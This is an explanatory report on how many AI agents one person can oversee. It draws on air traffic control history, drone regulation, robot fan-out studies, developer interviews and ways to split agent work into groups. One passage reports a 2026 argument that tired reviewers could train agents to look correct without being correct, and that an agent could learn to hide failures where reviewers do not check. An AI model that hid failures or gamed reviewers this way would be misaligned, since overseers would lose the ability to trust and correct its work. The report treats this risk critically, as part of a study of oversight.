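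The FAA then let traffic recover faster than it could train replacements. By the end of 1982, traffic was back to about its former level with about half the former workforce, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, which draws on visits to 51 facilities. This depended on continued overtime and shorter holidays. The NTSB found no significant number of accidents caused by air traffic control since the strike, but considered the safety margin too thin.

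It was also unclear how many errors controllers were making. The reporting system relied on controllers to report themselves or their colleagues, and a report usually led to disciplinary action. When investigators checked radar data, they found that aircraft had come closer together than the rules allowed and that no one had reported it. Supervisors might have noticed, but they were directing traffic almost full-time. Only 46 per cent of the facilities with suitable equipment were recording radar data, because many of the specialists who set up the recorders were also directing traffic. The FAA had kept aircraft moving partly by having the people who checked controllers direct traffic instead.

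*Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace* compares weekly counts of reported errors between January 1980 and July 1982, and finds fewer reported errors per flight after the strike than before it. This is the most favourable statistic from the period, but under-reporting weakens it. Controllers failed to report some errors both before and after the strike, so the comparison still has some value. However, fewer supervisors were watching after the strike, so reports could have fallen even if errors had not.

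The restructuring had major drawbacks. Magnuson reports airline losses of nearly $30 million a day in August 1981. According to the GAO, overtime in the control system rose from about 377,000 hours in the 1980 financial year to 908,000 in 1985. When the GAO surveyed the busiest facilities, 70 per cent of radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38 per cent of their controllers, and facility managers thought it was true of 4 per cent, so asking only the managers would have suggested that the workload was under control.

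The best evidence for entry limits comes from comparing safety while they were in force with safety after they were lifted. In January 1982 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, judged the system as safe as before the strike and advised the FAA to let traffic grow only as staffing allowed. When the GAO asked it to look again about four years later, the Foundation concluded that the system was no longer as safe as before the strike. By then the FAA had lifted its special restrictions and traffic had reached record levels. The number of fully qualified controllers had risen from about 3,400 just after the strike to more than 8,000, still far below the 13,200 before it. The Foundation's findings were expert judgements rather than measured accident rates, but they fit the view that limiting entry protected controllers at the peak by keeping flights on the ground. The strike gives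 little reason to think that half the staff could have handled all the traffic safely for long.

### Metropolis: the same traffic under four structures

The strike changed staffing, hours and traffic together. A simulation can hold the traffic constant and change only the structure. Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) did this in *Metropolis*, a European research project that imagined a future city with thousands of personal aircraft and delivery drones in the air at once. They compared four designs, from the least structured to the most:

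- **Full Mix.** Aircraft fly directly to their destinations. Software on board detects conflicts and steers around them.
- **Layers.** Aircraft still fly directly, but each band of heights is open only to aircraft heading in a certain range of directions.
- **Zones.** Aircraft follow rings around the city and spokes that connect them, much like a road system.
- **Tubes.** Aircraft follow a fixed three-dimensional network. A planner gives each flight a time at every junction before take-off, and the flight waits on the ground if no conflict-free path is available.

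Layers gave the best balance of safety and efficiency. Zones and Tubes did worse because their routes did not match the demand. People in the simulated city travelled in all directions, so fixed routes forced them into detours and crowded them onto the same paths while much of the sky stayed empty. Controllers' standard routes do better partly because airline traffic already runs in streams between large airports.

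Layers succeeded because it reduces the relative speed of aircraft flying at the same height. If aircraft fly at the same speed *V* in random directions, the average relative speed between two of them is about 1.27*V*. If a layer admits only headings within 45 degrees of each other, the average falls to about 0.26*V*. At a given density, conflicts become less frequent in the same proportion, so aircraft cruising in the layer have about 80 per cent fewer of them. Each aircraft can still fly straight to its destination, since the rule fixes only its height. Aircraft climbing or descending through other layers do not get this reduction in conflicts.

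Metropolis measured conflicts and flight efficiency. It had no human controllers, so it cannot show how much work any of the designs would save them. On capacity, it found that restricting one dimension removed most of the dangerous encounters and that further restrictions wasted space.

A successor project, Metropolis II, simulated drone deliveries over Vienna to compare three ways of keeping aircraft apart: a central planner, drones that resolved conflicts themselves, and a mixture of both. Morfin Veytia, Badea and colleagues (2022) reported benefits from central management. This need not contradict the first project, whose Tubes design combined central planning with a rigid network. The network could have caused the poor results even if the planning was useful, since an organisation can coordinate plans in advance without confining everyone to a few routes.

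### Smaller sectors, or none at all

In the workload model, splitting a sector adds handoffs and brings diminishing returns. Finck points out in *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* that splitting also leaves controllers less room to work in. A controller with a large sector can turn an aircraft early and gently to avoid another. In a small sector, the same turn may take the aircraft into a neighbour's airspace, so the controller must coordinate it or choose a different manoeuvre.

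Merging sectors can increase the workload in each one. After the 1981 strike, the FAA reduced the number of en-route sectors from 721 to 558 so that fewer teams could cover the country. In the GAO's survey, controllers who thought their workload was too high named the layout of sectors as a major reason, behind staff shortages, flow control and airline schedules. Two-thirds of supervisors said the FAA had already redrawn some of their sectors, but 70 per cent wanted further changes, mainly because sectors still had too much traffic or were too complex.

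Researchers have proposed abandoning sectors. In flight-centric control, first published in 2001 as "sectorless" air traffic management, a controller receives a set of flights and follows each one through a large airspace, which might cover a whole country, while other controllers' flights pass through the same airspace. Aircraft no longer need a handoff every few minutes, and controllers can share the load equally even when all the traffic is in one part of the airspace.

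This changes what controllers need to see and who settles conflicts. Finck notes that a controller typically has 10 to 15 aircraft in a conventional sector. Merging six sectors would put 60 to 90 on the screen, so software has to hide aircraft irrelevant to the controller's own flights. An allocation centre assigns each new flight to a controller based on workload, traffic flows or likely conflicts.

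Conflicts are the harder problem, as they are when many overseers share a set of agents. If six controllers each had 12 flights and any two flights were equally likely to conflict, about 85 per cent of conflicts would involve two controllers. Sectors avoid most of this because aircraft close enough to conflict are usually in the same sector. Flight-centric control removes handoffs but creates conflicts shared between controllers, unless the allocation centre assigns the same controller to flights that are likely to conflict.

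The concept uses a standing rule to determine which controller resolves a conflict between two flights. Software compares the flights' paths, fuel use, distance and time, and works out which flight a change of course would disrupt less. That flight's controller must resolve the conflict, and the other controller only observes. The two controllers don't have to negotiate, though both still spend some attention on the conflict.

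According to Finck, validation exercises found flight-centric control workable with conventional two-person teams and better software, and more efficient in fuel and cost than sector-based control. The same number of controllers can handle more traffic, or fewer controllers can handle the same traffic, but the current concept cannot deliver both gains at once. Most of the gain comes from spreading work evenly, so once all controllers are equally busy, more flights require more controllers or more automation.

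*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) reports simulator experiments on how to divide flights between a computer and controllers from the Maastricht centre. Most controllers rejected a division by area, with the computer running one sector and the person another. They preferred to divide flights by how much each was likely to interact with others. In a later, more realistic experiment, controllers again preferred this method, this time over a simpler division by traffic flow, although it was only slightly more efficient.

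Giving the computer the easy flights may save less work than expected. de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, recall a proposal from the 1990s to set aside flights that needed no action. It brought controllers little relief because they already gave those flights little attention. de Rooij and colleagues argue for also delegating some flights that need active control.

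In an earlier trial with six controllers, delegation also seemed to make participants drop the delegated flights from their mental picture of the traffic. This is the source of the time saving, but it becomes a hazard when a delegated flight conflicts with one the controller still handles, because the controller must then reconstruct a situation he or she had stopped following. De Rooij and colleagues consider letting the computer steer its own flights around the controller's. This would spare the controller that work, but the best solution may be to move the controller's aircraft instead.

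### Washington, 2025: a published route with almost no margin

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. Both aircraft were using established paths. According to the NTSB's testimony to Congress (2026), the helicopter followed the river south on two published helicopter routes, Route 1 and then Route 4. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 crosses the river above Route 4.

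A 200-foot ceiling was meant to keep helicopters on that stretch below arriving aircraft. In its preliminary findings of March 2025, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the ceiling over the eastern bank would pass only 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to runway 33. The Black Hawk was at about 278 feet when the aircraft collided. Flying 78 feet too high is a modest error for a helicopter at night, but it used up the entire margin.

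No other rule made up for this. AVweb, reporting on the board's final vote, gives the main cause as a helicopter route close to a runway approach without procedures to reduce the risk, together with several organisations' failure to deal with known dangers. A simple procedure could have kept helicopters off that part of Route 4 whenever a jet was landing on runway 33. Without one, someone had to keep the aircraft apart each time.

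That job often fell to pilots through visual separation, in which a pilot who has another aircraft in sight is responsible for staying clear of it. This works only if the pilot is looking at the right aircraft. KION, a Californian news outlet that covered the board's findings, reports that the helicopter pilots were watching a different aircraft when they believed they had the jet in sight.

The controller had little attention left to notice the mistake. One person was working both the helicopter and local control positions, and a controller told investigators they felt "overwhelmed" at the time. Yet the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed. Enough people were on duty for the traffic as a whole, but one of them still had more work than they could manage at the critical time.

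Data that could have revealed the danger existed before the collision. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. None of these encounters ended in a collision, so it was easy to treat them as normal for busy airspace. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy says the conditions for the accident were in place "long before the night of Jan. 29".

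The FAA closed that stretch of Route 4 in March 2025. The NTSB's 50 final recommendations cover helicopter route design, control procedures, safety data sharing and collision-avoidance equipment.

The accident shows how a standing arrangement can save work by leaving a risk unexamined. Controllers did not have to design a path for each helicopter, and on most days the arrangement needed little from them. The risk was visible beforehand in the distances between aircraft, though not in the number of escalations or accidents, but nobody with the power to change the route acted on it. One accident is not enough to tell whether published routes make flying more dangerous in general, and they may well have prevented other collisions.

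### Drones: shared plans and people for the exceptions

Drone operators are now applying procedural separation with much less human control of each flight. Low-altitude drones are too numerous and too small for conventional controllers to direct one by one. In the system NASA and the FAA developed, each operator shares its intended flights as blocks of airspace with start and end times. Software run by the operators or their service providers compares these plans before take-off. If two plans overlap, one operator must change its route or timing. People step in to handle exceptions, such as a drone leaving its planned block or a police helicopter needing the airspace.

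In July 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to use this kind of coordination to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace near Dallas. The companies' systems exchange plans directly, and no controller has to approve each delivery. This is the closest aviation has come to freeing people from having to resolve conflicts between pairs of aircraft. But it is weak evidence of how well the approach would work in difficult conditions, because there are few operators, their drones are similar, and low-altitude airspace is still mostly empty.

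Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, a pilot needs an FAA waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. The number of drones per pilot that the FAA has approved varies widely. Percepto, which makes drones that inspect industrial sites, has permission for one pilot to oversee up to 30, while light show companies fly hundreds under a single pilot. Show drones follow preprogrammed paths over an area closed to the public, and the pilot mainly has to decide whether to stop the whole show. Because that one decision covers every drone, the pilot's workload stays nearly constant as the show grows.

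In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would replace the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator, who would monitor largely automated flights and intervene when necessary. Operators would have to coordinate their plans to avoid conflicts. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have at most 100 drones active at once, which would limit the size of the operation as well as the load on each person.

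The permitted ratio of drones to pilots is a legal maximum and a poor guide to how busy a pilot is. If thirty inspection drones on separate sites each needed help once a week, their pilot would be idle most of the time. But if a storm reached ten of those sites at once, the pilot could have ten decisions to make within a few minutes. Drones cope with this better than airliners because they can land or return to base by themselves, which gives the pilot time to deal with them one at a time.

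## How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise well, a number they call fan-out. They estimate it from how long each machine can work alone and how much of a person's time it then needs. The same method applies to AI agents, but it leaves out several factors that would lower the estimate.

### Fan-out: time alone and time with a person

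Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. While one robot runs alone, the operator can attend to others, so

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

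A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1, and nobody can drive two at once.

In the illustrative team from the workload model, each agent escalates once every two hours and each escalation takes 4 minutes. An agent works alone for 116 minutes and then needs a person for 4, so the fan-out is 120/4 = 30. The workload model gives the same answer if it includes only the individual part, because 30 agents that each need 2 minutes an hour fill one person's hour.

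That person would have no time to spare. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With that limit, the person in the example could supervise 21 agents. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

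Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time in advance by giving robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were too high because people redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust. They switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and divided that by interaction time to get fan-out.

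In the main tests, eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 robots available. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

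One person could supervise more robots when the robots were more capable or the mazes were easier. The interface stayed the same, so the equation predicts similar effort per interaction across robots, and the estimates barely differed. But Olsen and Wood calculated those estimates from activity time and fan-out, because they could not observe when a person was thinking about a robot. The results are therefore consistent with the equation but do not independently confirm it.

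Making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots ran into trouble sooner. Yet 1.6 fast robots cover nearly twice as much ground as 4.4 slow ones. A faster AI agent could also reach its next difficult decision sooner, so one person would supervise fewer agents but get more work done. Fan-out is therefore a poor target by itself. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can increase neglect time just by slowing a robot down.

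Interaction time also depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of interaction time. A better button for approving agents' requests would therefore save little time if the overseer still had to work out what each agent was trying to do.

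### Waiting, and problems that nobody notices

The basic equation assumes that a person responds the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits an average of 4 minutes for attention, as long as the interaction itself takes, fan-out falls by about half, from 30 to 116/8 + 1 = 15.5.

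Machines wait mainly because the operator is busy with another machine or does not realise that anything is wrong. To compare these causes, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones that flew planned missions against a series of targets. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Waits for a busy operator averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds and made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

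Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent in the harder session, depending on the software participants used. The prediction fell by 36 per cent even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This approach, called management by exception, greatly reduces routine work, but the operator must still notice when the plan itself has gone wrong.

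Another version predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they weren't effectively controlling even four drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the designs is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about dashboards for overseeing agents, because a tool for managing workload can add to it.

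The revised equation counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's work, so it is deliberately cautious. For AI agents, the two kinds of waiting have different consequences. An agent that stops to ask for approval loses time in the queue, while one that has misunderstood its task and keeps going may do damage until someone notices. The number of escalations a person can answer is therefore a poor guide to how many agents that person can keep from going wrong.

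### One commander and about 100 robots

In November 2021, single commanders directed swarms of drones and ground robots through a mock town at a US Army training site at Fort Campbell, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude firmly that one person can. On the main test days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

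The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and could not see the vehicles directly. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started a phase of the plan with one signal, and software sent the orders to the vehicles. For tactics the commander added during the mission, the software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own path and tried to get around obstructions, and drones flew back when they had finished. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

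To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program combined these into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (3.1 per cent) were in overload, and the average score was about 47.

In the busiest shift, the commander's workload peaked while checking the status of vehicles already deployed. Distinguished visitors came that day, and the commander had to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. The opening plan needed only eight tactics, each for several vehicles, but vehicles soon blocked each other's paths and the simulated enemy disabled many of them. During the 35-minute demonstration, 16 per cent of workload scores were in overload, compared with 5 per cent in the rest of the shift.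 The highest score came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came after the visitors had left, when the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

With prepared group commands, routine direction took close to what Sycara and Lewis call constant effort, because the commander could give one order to ten vehicles as easily as to two. When exceptions arose, the commander had to deal with vehicles individually again. Workload also tended to rise before the commander issued new tactics, especially when the commander chose particular vehicles instead of letting the software choose.

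The researchers collected many workload scores, but several problems make them less reliable. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated it with a model. The noise meter failed during every shift, and stress appears to have raised some scores. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017, so a newcomer might have managed far less. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated vehicles because of rain.

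While one person commanded the swarm, other team members watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. The exercise shows that one trained person can direct a large swarm when others have prepared the plans and handle the support. This division of work limited the commander's workload, but the total human effort was much larger.

Workload can also depend on recent changes in the number of machines. In two studies with 34 participants in total, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found that people who monitored simulated drones still felt a heavier workload after the swarm shrank slightly. Larger changes weakened this effect. Taking two agents away from a tired overseer may therefore reduce how heavy the workload feels by less than expected.

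### What developers do with coding agents

Robots in a maze make visible progress or stop. A coding agent can work for an hour, announce that it has finished and be wrong, so much of the overseer's work comes afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they handle this. They found four kinds of oversight work:

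- **Control in advance.** Developers write standing instructions and list actions the agent must never take.
- **Planning together.** They draft a plan with the agent and break the job into small pieces that they can test separately.
- **Monitoring.** They watch the agent work and stop it if it goes off course.
- **Review afterwards.** They check the result, correct it or send it back.

The developers rarely monitored agents as they worked. Most gave their agents small tasks and waited for the result. Some found it hard to correct a straying agent midway, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. In fan-out terms, the agents had plenty of neglect time, but planning and review took up much of the developers' interaction time. Sending work back added to the interaction time, since an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code, and the developer then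 had to review everything again.

To save time, developers treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and code changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library well, they tended to trust the agent. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

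These shortcuts can greatly increase the number of agents a person appears able to supervise. Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes on each task, and one task in ten contains a serious error. The review times and detection rates below are illustrative:

| Review | Minutes per task | Errors caught | Fan-out | Errors missed per 100 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line | 60 | 90% | 1.5 | 1 |
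| Main changes | 15 | 60% | 3 | 16 |
| Test results only | 5 | 30% | 7 | 84 |

Moving from the slowest review to the fastest increases fan-out less than fivefold but missed errors 84-fold, because the person passes 12 times as many tasks and misses errors at seven times the rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the work. One developer in the study read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstrations.

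The study does not report how many agents each developer ran, so it cannot confirm any particular limit. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most of the 17 had generous access to tools. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that longer and more complex tasks may require more monitoring and harder reviews. The participants were also experienced users describing their own habits, and their descriptions may not match what they do late on a busy day.

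### How approving wears down the approver

Fan-out does not account for changes in a supervisor's ability over a workday or over several years. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that overseeing AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Approval fatigue can set in within a single session. In the Anthropic test described earlier, people caught far fewer dangerous commands once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Someone supervising 30 agents at the rates in the earlier example would make 15 decisions an hour and reach 50 in under three and a half hours. The comparison is loose, since a four-minute escalation gets more thought than a quick permission prompt, but it suggests that a person may be able to supervise fewer agents as the day goes on.

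Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can occur even when people aren't tired. People who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, and fluent explanations can increase their trust without making the answer any better. After a long run of correct suggestions, people also have little reason to look for a wrong one.

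Supervising agents can also erode a person's skills over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator must still take over in the hardest cases. A developer who stops writing code may gradually become worse at reviewing it, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go without having known the programming language a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

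Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simple-looking plans, training may reward agents for producing these rather than correct work. An agent that can predict which parts of its work a reviewer won't check could also learn to hide failures in them.

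One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but their paper presents no new measurements, and much of the research it reviews concerns chatbots, essay writing and older automation. This research gives reason to expect that overseers' performance will decline, but it doesn't show how much or how fast that happens to people who supervise agents.

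Most of their proposed remedies take up reviewers' time. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, switch between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the earlier example, if recording a view added 2 minutes to each 4-minute escalation, fan-out would fall from 30 to 20. Grouping related actions into one review could save some of that time. If an organisation doesn't allow for these measures when it sets its ratio of agents to people, it may start with a higher ratio, but its oversight may worsen over time.

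### Is the limit fewer than ten?

In September 2026 the management writer Tom Davenport suggested that one person can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents. Several results are close to that. People kept about nine of the best maze robots moving in the easier maze and five in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which operators controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. Air traffic controllers typically handle 10 to 15 aircraft in a sector, but they are professionals with standard routes and procedures to help them. The Anthropic engineer kept three or four coding sessions open, which is also well under ten.

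If "follow" means knowing what each agent is doing and why, ten agents is a reasonable rough ceiling for demanding work. That is too low as a general limit on supervision, since the swarm commanders directed about 100 vehicles without following each one, and too high for someone who must check difficult code line by line. None of these results comes from an experiment that varied the number of language-model agents per person and counted the errors that got through, so ten is still a guess for those agents, which matter most here.

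How many agents one person can supervise also depends on the purpose of the oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. The first requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as remote assistants for driverless cars do. The second requires the person to find errors in what the system does. The third requires people and AI together to do better than either alone, so people must correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. One person might be able to take over from any of 30 agents that ask for help, but find hidden errors in the work of only three.

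Even for a fixed purpose, the number of agents one person can supervise depends on the task and the agents' autonomy. Routine data entry with an automatic check needs less human time than a change to a payment system. An agent that can undo its own mistakes needs fewer interventions than one that cannot. An organisation can estimate its own limit by adding machines until the team's results stop improving, a point Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. For agents, the measure of results would have to count missed errors as well as finished tasks. This method requires many trials at each number of agents, and the limit may change with the next model.

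Interdependence between agents can lower the number further. The example's fan-out limit of 30 agents assumes that each one works independently. Adding the workload model's conflicts, at one per pair every hundred hours, lowers the limit to 24. At one conflict per pair every ten hours, the limit falls to 13, even though each agent asks for help no more often.

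## How can work be divided so that agents rarely depend on each other?

A person can supervise more agents if those agents rarely need the same things. Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, which keeps most conflicts within one team's airspace. AI agents can similarly be divided into groups, each with its own task, resources and overseer. Because agents can't be grouped by physical position, someone first has to work out which of them are likely to interfere with each other.

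### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon described systems that divide well as nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later it is nearly even within each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days it is almost the same throughout the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over longer periods the rooms affect each other only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

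Simon compares the boundaries between an organisation's departments to the walls between rooms. For agents, the equivalent of heat flow is how often two of them conflict. Suppose *n* agents work in groups of *m*. Two agents in the same group conflict *c* times an hour, and two agents in different groups conflict ε times an hour, where ε is much smaller than *c*. If a conflict takes *s* minutes to settle, conflict work in minutes per hour is

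s·[c·n(m − 1)/2 + ε·n(n − m)/2]

If groups stay the same size, the first term grows in proportion to the number of agents. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, so weak links between groups matter more as the system gets larger.

### Drawing the boundaries

Suppose the developer who oversaw the payment page now has to rebuild the entire online shop with 100 agents. She could divide the work in four steps:

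1. List the tasks and everything that more than one task touches. This includes files, database tables, accounts and budgets, but also shared decisions, such as how the shop records prices.
2. Draw the dependencies. Two tasks depend on each other if one needs the other's output or if both change the same thing. A thicker line can mark a dependency that comes up often.
3. Cut where the lines are fewest and thinnest. The payment form and the code that charges cards change together, so they belong in one group. Neither has much to do with product photographs.
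4. Give each group an owner and an interface. The owner is the person who oversees the group. The interface specifies what other groups may ask for and what they will get. For example, the delivery group may ask whether a customer has paid for an order, but may not open the payment tables.

Dividing agents by feature lets most work start and finish in one group. If a developer instead put the database agents in one group, the page agents in another and the testers in a third, every new feature would have to be handed off from group to group.

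Several groups will still share some resources. Two agents made incompatible edits to the configuration file, which she can split into one file per group. But the shop has only one customer database, so the groups that use it need standing rules.

Software can do part of the dividing. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) presents Co-Coder, a program that maps the dependencies between a project's files and gives closely connected files to the same agent. Where dependencies between agents remain, it schedules the work so that an agent can see the actual interfaces of the files it relies on instead of guessing them. Co-Coder finished 45 to 52 per cent sooner than agents working in sequence, and more of its code passed the tests. On one benchmark, a team of Claude Code agents that spread work aggressively, without regard to dependencies, passed 16.3 per cent of tests, compared with 20.1 per cent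 for the sequential method. When almost every file in a project depended on almost every other, Co-Coder put them all in one group and saved no time.

### What the division saves

At the earlier illustrative rates, 100 agents without groups form 4,950 pairs and cause 198 minutes of conflict work an hour. Ten groups of ten have 45 pairs each, or 450 in total. If each pair of groups interacts through one interface, and an interface causes as many conflicts as a pair of agents, the links between groups add another 45. Conflict work then falls to about 20 minutes an hour.

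Smaller groups have fewer internal pairs but more links between groups, so there is a best size:

| Groups | Agents in each | Pairs inside groups | Links between groups | Conflict work (min/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 198 |
| 5 | 20 | 950 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 450 | 45 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 190 | 16 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 1,225 | 51 |

Every row includes the 200 minutes of individual escalations, because an agent that needs approval to alter customer records needs it in any group. With ten groups, total work falls from 398 minutes an hour to about 220, or about 22 minutes for each of ten overseers. Doubling the number of agents would still at least double the total.

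The number of links between groups also grows quickly as groups are added. A thousand agents in groups of ten would have 4,950 such links if every group dealt with every other. Handling the conflicts across those links would take 198 minutes of human time an hour, as much as handling all the conflicts among the original 100 agents. If each group dealt with only five others, there would be 250 links and 10 minutes of work an hour. A large system therefore needs to limit which groups deal with each other, as well as which agents do.

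These savings assume that the contacts the developer removed were unnecessary, or that groups can handle them at the interface. The calculation replaces the 100 pairs of agents between any two groups of ten with a single link. If half of those pairs still had to deal with each other directly, and each of their conflicts took 4 minutes from each of the two groups' overseers, conflict work would be 198 minutes an hour. That is the same as before the division, assuming one person settled each conflict then.

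One set of tests suggests that planning the division beforehand works better than warning agents later. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares three arrangements in nine scripted scenarios. Agents succeeded in one scenario with no coordination, four with a detector that warned them about conflicts, and all nine with a planner that scheduled work to prevent collisions. The detector helped when tasks came one after another, but when agents worked at the same time, its warnings arrived after they had already made their edits.

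In another test, between 2 and 32 agents rewrote the same file at once. There were no conflicts with the planner. Without it, *n* agents caused *n* − 1 conflicts, probably because each agent after the first collided with the version already there. This growth is linear, so counting every pair of agents can overstate the conflicts that one shared file causes.

### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

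Anthropic has divided work among agents on a much larger scale in mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents in those attempts made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page about the project by Columbia University's DAPLab, they also duplicated work.

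The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that divides proofs into separate tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the platform stores each theorem's statement apart from its proof, and that nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming smaller, unproved statements. Each becomes a new task, and a shared graph records which statements depend on which. Any agent can find a statement that is ready for work and prove it without following the rest of the project. Once agents have proved all the smaller statements, the larger theorem holds automatically.

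Each lemma's statement is fixed in this system. Agents working elsewhere rely only on the statement, not its proof, so two agents can work on neighbouring lemmas without touching the same file. If a statement is false, no one can prove it, and any work that assumes it is wasted. Agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early.

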